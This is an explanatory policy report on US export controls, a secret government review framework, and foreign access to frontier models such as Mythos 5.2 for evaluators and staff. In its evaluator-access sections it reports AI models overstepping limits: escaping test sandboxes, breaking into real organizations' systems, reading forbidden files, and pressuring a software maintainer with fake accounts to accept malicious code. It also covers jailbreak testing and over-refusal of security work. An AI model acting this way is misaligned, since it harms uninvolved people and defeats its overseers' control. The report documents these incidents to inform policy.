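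Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* reports that the framework defines a covered frontier model as a closed model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either term. During the 30-day review, the models must stay in high-security environments, with limits on which employees can use them and detailed logs of who does. Officials from several parts of the administration take part in the review, and encouraged companies to submit near-final models. This makes the tests more realistic, since an early version may lack the safeguards in the public release, but it leaves little time to fix a serious problem before a planned launch.

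The framework excludes open models and states that nothing in it restricts them after release. This avoids a dispute over whether the government may stop someone from publishing, and officials could not have made Chinese developers take part anyway. But it means that the government does not review models that nobody can recall, even though it reviews ones that their developers can still monitor and switch off. An American company with a dangerous model could avoid review by publishing the weights. Few companies would give away their most valuable product just to avoid review, but the exclusion gives them no reason to be careful.

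Many companies with less advanced models will probably also be left out. They avoid the delay, but they get no early warning of what officials consider dangerous. If one of them trains a much stronger model next year, it may have to learn the government's expectations after its competitors have adapted to them.

### Whether the framework is a license

The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues that the government's steps have together created a licensing system that is "voluntary" in name only. The government now sets the standards, influences who gets early access and decides when developers may release a model to the public. In the center's view, the export controls on Anthropic serve as an implicit threat to any developer that declines to take part. The center also asks what would stop an administration from secretly naming the Republican National Committee a trusted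 partner before an election and leaving out the Democratic National Committee.

No such abuse is known, and the center concedes that the action against Anthropic's models may have been legitimate. It objects that nobody outside could tell. Two months later, Adam Conner, who wrote the center's critique, still had no published framework to examine. In *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026), he asked which models the framework covers, who has seen it and whether it rules out sharing models with foreign governments.

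The White House declined to comment to Axios on the framework. The order disclaims mandatory licensing and rejects "overly burdensome regulation." The accompanying White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), presents the policy as a way to strengthen cybersecurity and keep American AI in the lead.

The administration is right that a developer could legally ignore the framework, but the critics better explain how a developer would decide. If the government asks for two more weeks, a developer that agrees loses two weeks of sales, while one that refuses could receive an is-informed letter that forces it to shut the model off. Even a small chance of such a letter would persuade most companies to wait. OpenAI's case fits this explanation, though the company may also have wanted good relations with officials for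 other reasons.

The evidence for licensing comes mostly from June, before the framework existed. Since then, Anthropic has released Fable 5.2 to the general public, and no letter like the one in June has become public. This could mean that the government rarely interferes or that developers settle its objections privately before launch. Outsiders cannot tell which, because the framework is secret.

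Developers and customers might be better off with formal licensing in one respect, because a license applicant can usually read the criteria, gets a decision and has some way to contest a refusal. In June, Anthropic itself called for strong regulation with a durable, transparent process that applies equally to all frontier developers. Members of Congress have proposed bills to replace the framework.

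### Allied governments and the G7

The June order cut off partners in several allied countries. Five days later, while Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were still offline, the leaders of the G7, a group of seven large advanced economies, met in Evian, France. A photograph published by the Center for American Progress shows President Trump and other leaders there on June 17 in a session with AI executives, including Altman and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis.

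No public agreement appears to have followed on which countries or foreign companies would count as trusted partners. In August, it was still unclear whether any foreign government would qualify for early access under the American framework. When Axios asked, the European Union declined to comment and Britain did not respond.

Allies must therefore rely on their relations with individual developers and on Washington's willingness to leave those relations alone. A common list could help because a Danish power company, for instance, would know in advance whether it could get a new model and how to qualify. But the list could also delay access if every member government had to approve each name. The governments in the Wassenaar Arrangement, for example, took four years to correct their control on intrusion software.

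### Who can use restricted models in December 2026

Access is now much wider than in April. On October 6, Anthropic merged Glasswing with a program that had given vetted security teams access to its Opus and Sonnet models with reduced safeguards. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes three levels of access, all including the Mythos models.

The lowest level, Defense Access, covers work such as responding to attacks and analyzing malware. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* opens it to individuals with a paid account, who must prove their identity and describe their security work. Anthropic aims to answer applications within two days. A freelance bug hunter with an ordinary subscription can apply to use the latest model, Mythos 5.2, but may have to pay for each use. Eight months earlier, only about 50 organizations could use its predecessor.

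Red Team Access is for organizations that attack systems with the owner's permission, and allows up to 75 users. Specialized Access is for testing power grids, flight systems and transfers between banks, and allows up to 25. Anthropic and the US government jointly review every application for Specialized Access in depth, with no target date. Former Glasswing members move into Specialized Access and need no new approval for current models.

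In Anthropic's developer console, an organization that exceeds its seat limit loses the program's access in every workspace until it removes the extra users. An administrator who adds a 26th person to a Specialized team could therefore interrupt the work of the other 25.

Foreign applicants appear to be eligible for all three levels. Anthropic accepts passports and national identity cards, and a testing firm can qualify for Red Team Access with accreditation under CHECK, a British government scheme. Glasswing members in other countries are also moving to Specialized Access. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, from October, says the company was working with the US government to make more US and foreign organizations eligible. A foreign grid operator may therefore need US government approval before it can use the least restricted version.

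Biologists can also apply for Mythos 5.2 through a separate life sciences program, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. The general public gets Fable 5.2, the version with stronger safeguards. OpenAI has a comparable specialized model, GPT-6 Cyber. There is no complete public list of either company's current users, so outsiders cannot count how many are foreign.

On November 30, Anthropic gave American agencies another option by making Mythos 5.2 available in AWS GovCloud, a part of Amazon's cloud for government customers. Anthropic's *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden* (2026) calls GovCloud the first region where approved customers can use Mythos on work covered by ITAR, the State Department's export rules for weapons. US citizens operate the infrastructure. To check weapons software there, a defense agency needs both Anthropic's approval as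 a defender and a system that meets the arms-export rules.

### What each list asks of an applicant

Red Team Access and the June 26 annex offer the clearest comparison because both determined which organizations could use a Mythos model with fewer safeguards.

| | Red Team Access, December 2026 | Annex A, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Anthropic | The Commerce Department |
| Who applies | The organization that wants access | Under the June 12 letter, Anthropic had to seek licenses |
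| Location | One factor in assessing the risk of diversion or forced access | American institutions |
| Work | Authorized testing, with proof of experience | No published test |
| Security | Login protection, controlled devices, background checks and other measures | "Appropriate safeguards," not publicly specified |
| People covered | A named team of up to 75 | All employees, including foreign nationals |
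| After a refusal | The organization may reapply after seven days | No published procedure |

Suppose a testing firm in Estonia has five employees and no well-known accreditation. To get Red Team Access, it would need at least a year of business registration, public information about its services, two testers with recognized qualifications, and recent evidence of its work, such as a redacted report. It would also have to attest to its security measures. It would need separate approval to use the model for clients, who could not prompt the model themselves. This is a lot of paperwork for a small firm, but the firm can see which requirements it doesn't meet and correct that.

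This file would not have gotten the firm onto the annex in June, because the firm was not an American institution. It could have asked Anthropic to apply for a license on its behalf, but Anthropic would have had to decide whether one small customer was worth the effort during a crisis.

A large American bank might have had the opposite experience. Once Commerce had listed the bank, the exemption covered every employee, although Anthropic could still limit access further. Under the current program, the bank has to name its testing team, and only that team can use the access. The safety list is therefore stricter than the export list was about individuals inside an approved organization, but less strict about which organizations can get in.

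Nationality also plays some part in the safety list. In its October terms, Anthropic considered the legal environment an organization works in and the risks that someone could divert the model's abilities or that a government could compel access. Similar concerns motivate export controls, and Anthropic already excludes companies with majority Chinese ownership. But for an applicant in Estonia or Brazil, Anthropic weighs location alongside the applicant's work and security.

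Anthropic is also more cautious with organizations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers, because these organizations are more likely to repurpose the model or pass it on. Government testing teams can still apply, and the NSA was an early Glasswing member. American export controls would not have prevented the NSA's access, since they are meant to keep technology from other countries' intelligence services. A developer worried about misuse by any government would have to ask the NSA some of the same questions it asks a foreign agency. Anthropic now reviews applicants for Specialized Access together with the US government, which the NSA is part of.

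## Access for foreign evaluators, researchers and staff

Evaluators study a model to find out what it can do and how its safeguards fail, whereas a power company on a partner list uses the model to protect its own systems. Evaluation is most useful before launch, while the developer can still change the safeguards, and it often requires a version with some of them switched off. Many of the people who evaluate models, or who fix the problems afterwards, are foreign persons under US export law.

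### British testing before September 2026

Britain set up its AI Security Institute (AISI) in 2023. It has no power to demand access to models, but American developers voluntarily let it test theirs. According to *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026), Anthropic said in September 2025 that it had given government researchers its systems at several stages of development, along with non-public configurations, early safeguards, classifier data and internal security information. The researchers tried to get around the safeguards, and Anthropic changed them in response to what they found.

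In April 2026, AISI published its tests of Mythos Preview, the first model to finish the institute's simulated 32-step network attack. The model succeeded in three of ten attempts, according to TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. AISI also tested Fable 5 before its June launch and made some progress toward a universal jailbreak.

This work continued after the June order. Anthropic included AISI's cyber tests in the system card (the technical report published with a model) for Claude Opus 5, which came out after Mythos 5. Ticong adds that AISI could test Mythos 5 when Anthropic otherwise limited the model to selected US organizations.

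In July, AISI found that during some of that testing, models had acted against real people who had nothing to do with the evaluation. It counted 19 unauthorized actions in 10 of 122 runs, 17 of them by Mythos 5. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it (AISI, 2026). The maintainer refused, and AISI found no real-world harm. The testers had deliberately given the models internet access and turned off the provider's cyber safeguards.

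AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations, and Anthropic paused some external cyber evaluations of its models, both within weeks of Anthropic's next Mythos release.

### The exclusion from Mythos 5.1

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 and its public version, Fable 5.1, on September 1. About a week later, the Financial Times reported that AISI had not received Mythos 5.1 to test before launch, the first time a developer had denied the institute such access to a major model. The newspaper also reported that comparable American organizations did get access. METR, an American evaluator, was among the outside testers.

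Anthropic did not explain the decision. It had announced that Mythos 5.1 was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations" and that it was working with the US government to add domestic and international partners as quickly as possible. Like any customer, AISI could presumably use Fable 5.1 from launch day, but the classifiers would have been on and it would have been too late to influence the release.

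The British government avoided criticizing Anthropic. A Cabinet Office spokesperson told ITPro that AISI still worked closely with the company, and that "only last week" it had tested OpenAI's most powerful model, GPT-6 Astra, before its public release (ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*). In private, British officials feared that American AI companies were turning protectionist in line with the Trump administration.

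The outside reactions TNW collected depended on what people thought AISI was for. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, called the exclusion a "worrying precedent" and noted that AISI has more overall capacity than CAISI, its American counterpart. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute expected more exclusions, because Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset. Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, blamed the voluntary system and argued that governments should require independent testing. A British law could not easily force an American company to hand over a model it had not yet offered in Britain, but it could make testing a condition of selling there.

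### The White House request

On September 22, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Kelly (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that AISI did not receive these models for testing either. Two days later, Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies to keep new models from AISI until the US government had tested them.

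*White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that a British official confirmed Politico's story to Bloomberg. A senior American official defended the request to Politico, saying it "has been our policy with every new frontier model that comes out." The stated aim was to secure US systems before sharing the models with partners. Anthropic declined to comment to Politico, and OpenAI declined to comment to Bloomberg.

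The existence of the request is therefore fairly well established, but nobody has confirmed that it kept Mythos 5.1 from AISI. Politico reported only that Anthropic appeared to have complied so far. Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, states the connection as fact and dates the White House's instruction to September. Mythos 5.1 came out on 1 September, so an instruction given later that month cannot explain the exclusion. A policy as old as the American official suggested could explain it, but that leaves open why AISI got Fable 5 in June and GPT-6 Astra around the start of September. The request concerned the order of testing and did not rule out British tests, so OpenAI may have finished the American review first.

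On October 11, the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had withdrawn the request after lobbying by Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan. Trump's representatives and the two companies did not immediately comment for Reuters' account of the story, which the Straits Times published as *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026).

The next Mythos release suggests that the reversal was real. Anthropic launched Mythos 5.2 on November 9. Two days later, *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviewed its system card, which includes a section on testing by AISI and a report by METR. AISI had evidently tested the model by the launch or at most two days afterwards, so it appears to have missed one Mythos release.

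### ENISA's three-month wait

The European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, waited until September for its first Mythos model, Mythos 5. Anthropic had offered the EU access in early June after weeks of negotiation, but the export order canceled the offer days later, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). An EU spokesman confirmed on September 10 that ENISA was testing the model, according to The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026).

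The license requirement was in force for only 18 days of those three months. After June 30, Anthropic could lawfully have given ENISA access at any time. Some of the delay may have come from Anthropic's talks with the US government about foreign partners, and some from ordinary negotiation with Brussels over terms. Neither side has published an account of the talks.

Anthropic had already replaced Mythos 5 by the time ENISA could use it. Nieuws.nl's *EU-cyberwaakhond test Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI* (2026) notes that Mythos 5.1 remained closed to the agency. Testing the older model can still help ENISA find weak points in European systems, but it reveals less about what the newest model could do to them. OpenAI had already given the agency its latest models, including GPT-6 Astra.

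No public statement appears to settle whether ENISA now has Mythos 5.2. If Anthropic treats the agency as a former Glasswing member, it should have the current model through Specialized Access.

### Foreign staff and the repair of Fable 5

The June 12 order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* describes how the company cut off these employees and its customers from both models.

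This was awkward because Anthropic had to repair Fable 5's safeguards to get the order lifted. To fix a jailbreak, engineers have to run the reported prompts against the model, see which ones get through, train a new classifier and check how much harmless work it blocks. A Canadian engineer on a work visa might have been allowed to edit the classifier, which is a separate system from the model, but she couldn't have tested it on Fable 5. Even if she had designed the original classifier, her American colleagues would have had to test her work and decide how much of the results they could show her.

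Losing part of a team can also reduce its capacity by more than the share of people lost. Suppose a safeguards team has twelve members, five of them foreign persons, and every change needs an author and a reviewer who can both use the model. If the five lose access, the number of possible pairs falls from 66 to 21, so losing 42 percent of the members removes 68 percent of the pairs.

The number of foreign persons on Anthropic's safety staff is not public. Just Security cites an estimate that, as of July 2023, about 70 percent of leading AI researchers in the United States were born or educated abroad. That figure overstates the share of researchers a nationality rule would affect, because it includes naturalized citizens, green-card holders and Americans who studied in other countries.

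There is no public evidence that the order slowed the repair. Anthropic finished the new classifier in about two weeks, with its foreign staff cut off for most of that time, and nobody has said how long the work would have taken with everyone available.

The June 26 letter exempted Anthropic's foreign employees, but only for Mythos 5, the version without cyber classifiers. Read literally, it let them use Mythos 5 again but barred them for four more days from the version whose classifiers needed repair. Officials may not have intended this distinction.

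### Vetting employees individually

The idea of excluding foreign employees predated the June order. The Information reported that administration officials had suggested barring foreign staff at American labs from frontier models, and that industry objections kept the proposal out of the June 2 executive order. Three days after that order, a presidential memorandum on national security instead directed the Pentagon, the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies to help willing AI companies secure their models, including by helping to vet personnel.

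Just Security recommends that labs adopt technology control plans, which defense contractors and chipmakers have long used to employ foreigners around controlled technology. Such a plan sets out who may see what, and how the company will screen, train and monitor them. The amount of vetting would depend on the damage an employee could do:

- Most employees would need only a check of their immigration status and of government lists.
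- People who use unreleased models, or run tests on cyberattacks or on biological and other weapons, would get a closer review of their ties to certain countries.
- The few who can move model weights or disable safeguards would get the most rigorous review, with continuing checks.

A lab would also have to keep different records from a chipmaker or an aerospace company. An aerospace company can log who opened a controlled drawing, but an AI model can produce controlled information that was not in any file. Just Security therefore recommends that labs log employees' prompts and the model's answers.

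California law complicates the vetting. An employer that hires an outside investigator to screen staff must disclose the nature of the inquiry, get written permission and let the employee request a copy of the report. This is a problem when the investigator is looking for foreign spies, because a suspect could read the findings. Government vetting could avoid this, because agencies could keep the sensitive material and send the lab only a recommendation.

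Some employees would still need export licenses. Each application covers one person, who must stay away from the controlled work until BIS decides. License exceptions cover some technology for nationals of partner countries, but no comparable exception exists for Chinese nationals, who are a large part of the field. According to Just Security, 38 percent of researchers who published at leading AI conferences did their undergraduate degrees in China. The State Department's policy is to deny licenses for Chinese nationals to receive weapons-related information covered by its rules, so a lab might have to keep them out of certain weapons evaluations altogether.

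Nationality would still affect individual vetting. A Chinese researcher who visits her parents in China every summer, unlike her Irish colleague, has regular contact with a country of concern. But a reviewer can look at her case and approve her, which the June 12 order did not allow Anthropic to do. A control plan would not prevent Commerce from sending another letter that covers all foreign persons, but a lab that already had a plan could at least send officials a list of vetted employees on the first day and ask for an exemption.

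### Academics and independent testers

Outside researchers need only an account, time and ingenuity to look for jailbreaks in a public model like Fable, and the bounty before the June launch relied on such people. The 18-day shutdown excluded all of them, including Americans. This hardly mattered while the model was off, because nobody could use a jailbreak to do harm. But it also meant that independent testers could not attack the new classifier on the public service before Fable 5 returned with it on July 1.

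A nationality rule that left the model running for Americans would hinder this research more. A criminal abroad could borrow an American's account, but an honest student in São Paulo would stop testing, or would find a jailbreak and hesitate to report it because the report would prove she had used the model without permission. Bounty organizers would have to check citizenship before letting anyone start.

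University groups would have to treat their foreign members differently. If a professor at a US university ran experiments on a controlled model through one shared account, her foreign students could not use the account, and she might need a license to discuss some of the model's answers with them. The 2017 exemption for reporting software flaws would help little because it does not cover access to a model.

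Today, a foreign researcher can use Fable 5.2, or apply for Mythos 5.2 through Anthropic's programs for cyber defenders and biologists. Neither program clearly suits someone who studies how models deceive their users or evade supervision. An application might succeed if the researcher can present the work as security research, but that would depend on how a reviewer interprets the project.

Researchers without special access can still study what developers publish. In *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the Centre for AI Security and Safety at Simula, a Norwegian research institute, compares that card with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google to judge how transparent and verifiable the reporting is. This method works under any export rule. It can reveal that a developer left out a test it used to report, but it cannot show that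 a reported result is wrong.

### Law, pressure or the developer's choice

People outside these negotiations often cannot tell why a tester lost access. The law may have forbidden access, officials may have pressured the developer, or the developer may have decided on its own. A license exception helps in the first case, diplomacy in the second, and a better testing agreement in the third.

| Who lacked access | Legal bar | Government pressure | Developer's choice |
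|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's foreign staff, June | Yes, under the June 12 letter | Not needed to explain it | No sign of it |
| Foreign users testing Fable 5, June | Yes | Not needed to explain it | Only for Americans, whom the letter did not exclude |
| ENISA, Mythos 5, June to September | For 18 days | Possible, since Anthropic discussed foreign partners with officials | Possible, in negotiations over terms |
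| AISI, Mythos 5.1, September | None known | Suspected but unconfirmed | Possible, after the July incident |
| AISI, Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol and Luna, September | None known | Request reported, and confirmed by a British official | The companies could apparently have refused |

A legal bar is usually the easiest to identify, because it rests on a regulation or a dated letter. But an is-informed letter need not be public, so the absence of a known one does not quite prove that none exists.

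For Mythos 5.1, the most useful evidence would be the date and wording of the first request from the National Cyber Director's office. If the office made a request in August that covered AISI, pressure would be the likely explanation, especially if Anthropic had already scheduled the British tests and then canceled them. If the first request came after September 1, the decision was probably Anthropic's or followed from some other agreement with the government, possibly the voluntary framework that the White House finished in August. If AISI counts as a trusted partner that has to wait for the government's 30-day review, the framework could have delayed AISI's tests without any separate request, but outsiders cannot check this while the text is secret.

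The July incident is the best reason to think Anthropic might have acted alone. AISI paused its most dangerous cyber tests from August until about October 1, when it resumed most of its work, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). Anthropic may not have wanted to send a stronger Mythos to a laboratory that was still rebuilding its defenses. But OpenAI gave AISI GPT-6 Astra during the pause, so the institute could clearly still do some testing. No source connects the pause with the exclusion, and showing a connection would require correspondence between Anthropic and AISI about security conditions.

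The return of access does not help distinguish between these explanations either. AISI resumed most of its testing around October 1, and the White House reportedly withdrew its request by October 11. Whichever obstacle had mattered was gone a month before Mythos 5.2 came out.

### Why a developer might limit testers

Giving an evaluator access to a model poses a greater security risk than giving a hospital access. The evaluator may receive the model with its safeguards off, and it collects working methods for defeating the safeguards on the public version. Someone who stole AISI's notes on an unreleased model could learn which attacks nearly worked before the developer had fixed the weaknesses they exposed.

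Testing can also cause harm even if no one steals anything. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped from an isolated test environment through an unknown software flaw and reached the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic then searched its own records, and its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* describes three cases in which Claude got onto the internet during tests involving outside evaluation environments and broke into real organizations' systems. The company later disclosed a fourth case. During outside testing of Mythos 5.1, a partner saw the model exploit a weakness in its test environment to read files it was not supposed to reach. Anthropic rated this incident as low in severity.

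These incidents justify strict conditions on how evaluators work. They are weaker evidence for treating evaluators differently by country, because American companies' tests failed in much the same way as the British institute's. AISI has since tightened its controls on internet access, begun monitoring evaluations in real time and reconsidered how it designs them. A developer could require the same of METR or a university before giving either one a model with its safeguards off.

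Every additional organization with access is another possible source of leaks. Suppose each one has a 1 percent chance per year of leaking something important, independently of the others. With 20 organizations, the chance of at least one leak in a year is about 18 percent, and with 200 it is about 87 percent. A developer with a dangerous new model and only a few testers therefore has good reason to be careful about adding each one. Once 200 partners have the model, adding AISI would raise the risk of a leak by only about 0.13 percentage points.

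Excluding foreign evaluators does less to protect a model if spies can steal it directly from the developer. Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist at AISI, told the Guardian in October that AI companies could not stop a hostile country from stealing their models.

The White House's reason for going first is stronger when a model is unusually good at finding software flaws. A foreign government with early access could discover holes in American systems before anyone had patched them, and even a friendly government's intelligence agencies might want to keep such discoveries secret. A short American head start would reduce that risk. The argument is weaker for a model about to go on sale to the public, because foreign governments can soon buy access anyway. Withholding such a model from AISI delays British access by perhaps a few weeks, but it does so while AISI's findings could still change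 the model's safeguards.

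## Arguments that the controls help or hinder safety, and proposed reforms

The June order's defenders and many of its critics agree that a government sometimes needs the power to stop a dangerous AI release. The Center for American Progress, which objects to the administration's "voluntary" framework, says Congress may need to give the president a clear, temporary power to restrict models. The two sides disagree about whether export controls are a suitable form of that power, and how dangerous a model has to be before the government uses them.

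*Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) describes two ways to judge the danger. Under an incremental-risk approach, officials ask whether a model gives adversaries much that they cannot already get elsewhere. Under a capability-based approach, officials act because the model has a sensitive ability, even if other models have it too. Anthropic's defense in June was an incremental-risk argument. Hoefer thinks agencies will drift toward the capability-based approach because it is easier to administer, but it could cover nearly every frontier model.

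### Stopping a release and getting a repair

A developer loses money while it holds back a finished model, and it may fear that a competitor will launch first. In September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, and more than a dozen other organizations wrote to Senate leaders that AI companies cannot be trusted to set the rules that protect public safety. They cited whistleblowers' accounts and a summer of incidents involving AI agents. They wanted binding standards and mandatory independent audits, so their letter supports government power over releases but not necessarily the use of export law.

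The June order showed how quickly export law can force an unwilling company to act. Both models were offline about nine hours after the government's first call. Hoefer adds that nobody can "un-export" a capability once it has spread, so a government that waits for proof may act too late. This argument is strongest for model weights. A developer can still shut down a hosted model later, although it cannot recover the answers users have already collected.

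Acting quickly helps only if officials have identified a real danger, and they have published no evidence that Amazon's technique unlocked Mythos-level abilities. Chatham House also points out that restricting models around their release does not slow development. Anthropic could have kept training a stronger model throughout the 18 days.

The threat of a shutdown also gives officials leverage. Within two weeks of the order, Anthropic trained a new classifier. It also promised the government early access to future models, and OpenAI held back GPT-5.6 when asked. These are probably the best results defenders of the order can cite, though Anthropic was already doing some of what it promised.

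But officials can use the same leverage for purposes unrelated to safety. The Center for American Progress worries that an administration could secretly demand changes to a model's answers about politics as a condition of its release. RUSI argues that without a common standard each developer has to negotiate alone, and that a company the Pentagon has just labeled a supply chain risk is in a poor position to refuse. A published list of tests and required fixes would still let officials press developers on safety but make it harder to demand anything else.

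### Time for defenders to patch

Restricting a powerful cyber model can give defenders time to repair software before attackers get similar tools. Mowshowitz argues in *The Once And Future Fable #5* that giving both sides the same model at the same time is bad because attackers can do a lot of damage before defenders finish patching. Defenders therefore need a better model and earlier access to it.

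Restricted deployment gives defenders only a short head start. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) cites a July estimate by Britain's AISI that the cyber abilities of leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind those of the best closed models. Project Glasswing's members had been reporting about 1,100 verified vulnerabilities a day. At that rate, they would report roughly 130,000 to 230,000 in four to seven months. Many would remain unpatched for longer than that, because someone has to write each patch and every affected organization has to install it.

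This is a good argument for Glasswing, which gave defenders a stronger model before the public had one, but not for the June order, which led Anthropic to take Mythos 5 away from defenders too. The approved American institutions got it back after two weeks, but foreign defenders, many of whom maintain software that Americans rely on, had to wait longer.

Security professionals made a similar objection within two days of the order. Alex Stamos, a former Facebook security chief, organized an open letter asking Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross to lift the controls. Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026) counted more than 40 signatories on the evening of June 14, including Katie Moussouris and the chief executive of the security company Sophos. Two days later the letter had nearly 150, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown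 rattles cyber defenders* (2026).

The signatories argued that the restrictions hurt defenders more than attackers, and that other leading models had the same weakness Amazon had found. According to Defense One (2026), they wrote that Fable 5's protections were so aggressive that security professionals had joked about them on launch day. Edgard Capdevielle, who runs the security company Nozomi Networks, told SC Media that policy binds defenders but not attackers.

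The letter's claim that other models could do the same work is in tension with its claim that losing access hurt defenders. Defenders could have switched to those models and lost little, unless Fable 5 was much better, in which case removing it also denied attackers something. The claims are easier to reconcile if they apply to different models. Other public models could reproduce what Amazon got out of Fable 5, so removing it denied attackers little. Mythos 5 had no public equivalent and only vetted partners could use it, so removing it hurt defenders much more than attackers. Many of the signatories work for companies that sell security products, which gives them both expertise and a commercial interest in keeping access.

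Safeguards can create the same problem without any government order. In July, OpenAI models that had escaped from a test broke into another company's network. The *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026), from five Democratic senators, says the victim had to rely on a Chinese model to investigate because leading US models refused too much of the work. That company needed a program that verifies defenders quickly, ideally before anyone attacks them, and lifting an export control would not have helped it.

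### When a report leads to a shutdown

Amazon's researchers found a weakness in the model and told its developer, as researchers are supposed to do. Soon afterwards the government shut off the model for everyone, including Amazon. A tester who expects a shutdown may report a minor flaw only to the developer, describe it vaguely or keep quiet. If officials treat reports as grounds for a recall, companies could also misuse them as an easy way to take a competitor's product off the market.

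Anthropic promised in June to tell the government about significant jailbreaks, but the Commerce Department kept the power to restore the controls, so each report could be used as evidence for restoring them. Stamos told Axios that the government had set a precedent "that American models can't do defensive security research," which suggests that companies might also block more security work to avoid controls.

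There is no public evidence that reporting has fallen since June. Anthropic opened a channel on HackerOne, a bug bounty platform, for reporting cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5, and announced a team to monitor its main reporting channels around the clock. Comparing the number of reports before and after June would help, but an increase could simply reflect the new channel. Officials could reduce the risk of a decline by promising not to restrict a model over a reported flaw while the developer is fixing the flaw on an agreed schedule, unless attackers are already using it.

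### Secret decisions and favoritism

The government restricted Anthropic's models over abilities that Anthropic later reproduced with models from OpenAI and China's Moonshot. Officials may have had a good reason to treat Fable 5 differently, such as the stronger model behind its classifiers. But they did not publish it, so outsiders cannot tell whether the different treatment was justified or was retaliation in the Pentagon's dispute with the company. The Center for American Progress adds that a president could block one company's model while approving a model from a competitor, perhaps a company in which his family has invested.

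Governments need to keep some details of a particular threat secret, because explaining exactly how a jailbreak works may help others use it, and evidence about foreign intelligence services may come from secret sources. These reasons do not justify withholding the rules for deciding when a threat is serious enough to act on.

The senators asked for those rules on August 3, along with the legal basis for restrictions and the process for appeal. They also asked how officials would distinguish an isolated jailbreak or a repairable flaw from an ability that creates unacceptable risk, and whether officials would treat developers with comparable models alike. They requested an unclassified answer within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary. That would protect sensitive evidence and still let companies read the criteria.

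### Allies and Chinese models

Foreign customers now know that they can lose an American model overnight. In *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance*, Froman writes that they can either accept that risk or use domestic or open models, largely Chinese, that are slightly less capable and carry other risks. He expects some countries to accept a weaker model to avoid depending on Washington.

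European governments already wanted more independence in AI. RUSI reports that the European Commission had announced a technological sovereignty package, including open-source AI tools and a proposed law to expand computing capacity. In Britain, a group of companies including BAE Systems and Thales UK announced plans for the country's first "fully sovereign frontier AI model." RUSI argues that the cutoff strengthened this movement. The projects cannot be attributed to the order itself, because governments and companies take months to prepare such plans.

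A supplier can offer foreign customers some reassurance by promising to go to court if any government orders it to suspend their service, as Microsoft promised its European cloud customers in 2025. But a lawsuit helps customers only if a judge quickly blocks the order, and no judge did so during the 18 days in June.

There is little evidence that customers have switched. RUSI notes that Alibaba's Qwen is the most downloaded model family on Hugging Face, that Singapore's national AI program builds on it and that Huawei markets DeepSeek in Africa and Latin America. Price and the freedom to modify open models could explain all of this. The senators wrote that the share price of a Chinese lab on the US Entity List roughly doubled after the order. The increase suggests that investors expected the lab to benefit, but it does not show that any customer switched. No public survey or sales data appears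 to isolate the order's effect.

Such a shift would matter for safety because nobody can monitor an open model that a customer runs on its own computers. If a bank in Madrid moved its programmers from Fable 5 to a downloaded model, Anthropic's classifiers would no longer check their requests, and AISI's advice to Anthropic would no longer affect the model they used. The bank would probably be harmless, but if many ordinary customers left, American developers would have less money for safeguards, and American officials would have less influence over which models the world uses.

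### Emergency powers in two House bills

Two bipartisan bills from July 2026 would create emergency powers designed for AI. Representatives Jay Obernolte (R-CA) and Lori Trahan (D-MA) introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026). According to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, it contains one part of the broader AI legislation they had already drafted and would require independent audits and transparency reports from large developers. On July 23, Representatives Ted Lieu (D-CA) and Nathaniel Moran (R-TX) followed with the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026).

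| | June 12 letter | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Commerce Secretary | Commerce Secretary | Homeland Security Secretary, after consulting Commerce and the intelligence director |
| Grounds | Risk of diversion to foreign military intelligence | Imminent catastrophic risk | An incident that has already occurred |
| Advance notice | None | Notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger is too imminent | Not required |
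| Duration | No limit | Up to 45 days, then renewable orders of up to 90 days | No limit |
| Review by the department | No published procedure | Decision within 30 days of a request for a hearing | Decision within five days of a petition |
| Review by a court | Few grounds for a challenge | After a final order, with an exception for some constitutional claims | Petition to a federal appeals court within 60 days |
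| Maximum civil penalty | $374,474 per violation, or twice the transaction's value | $10 million per violation, with each day counted separately | $20 million per day |

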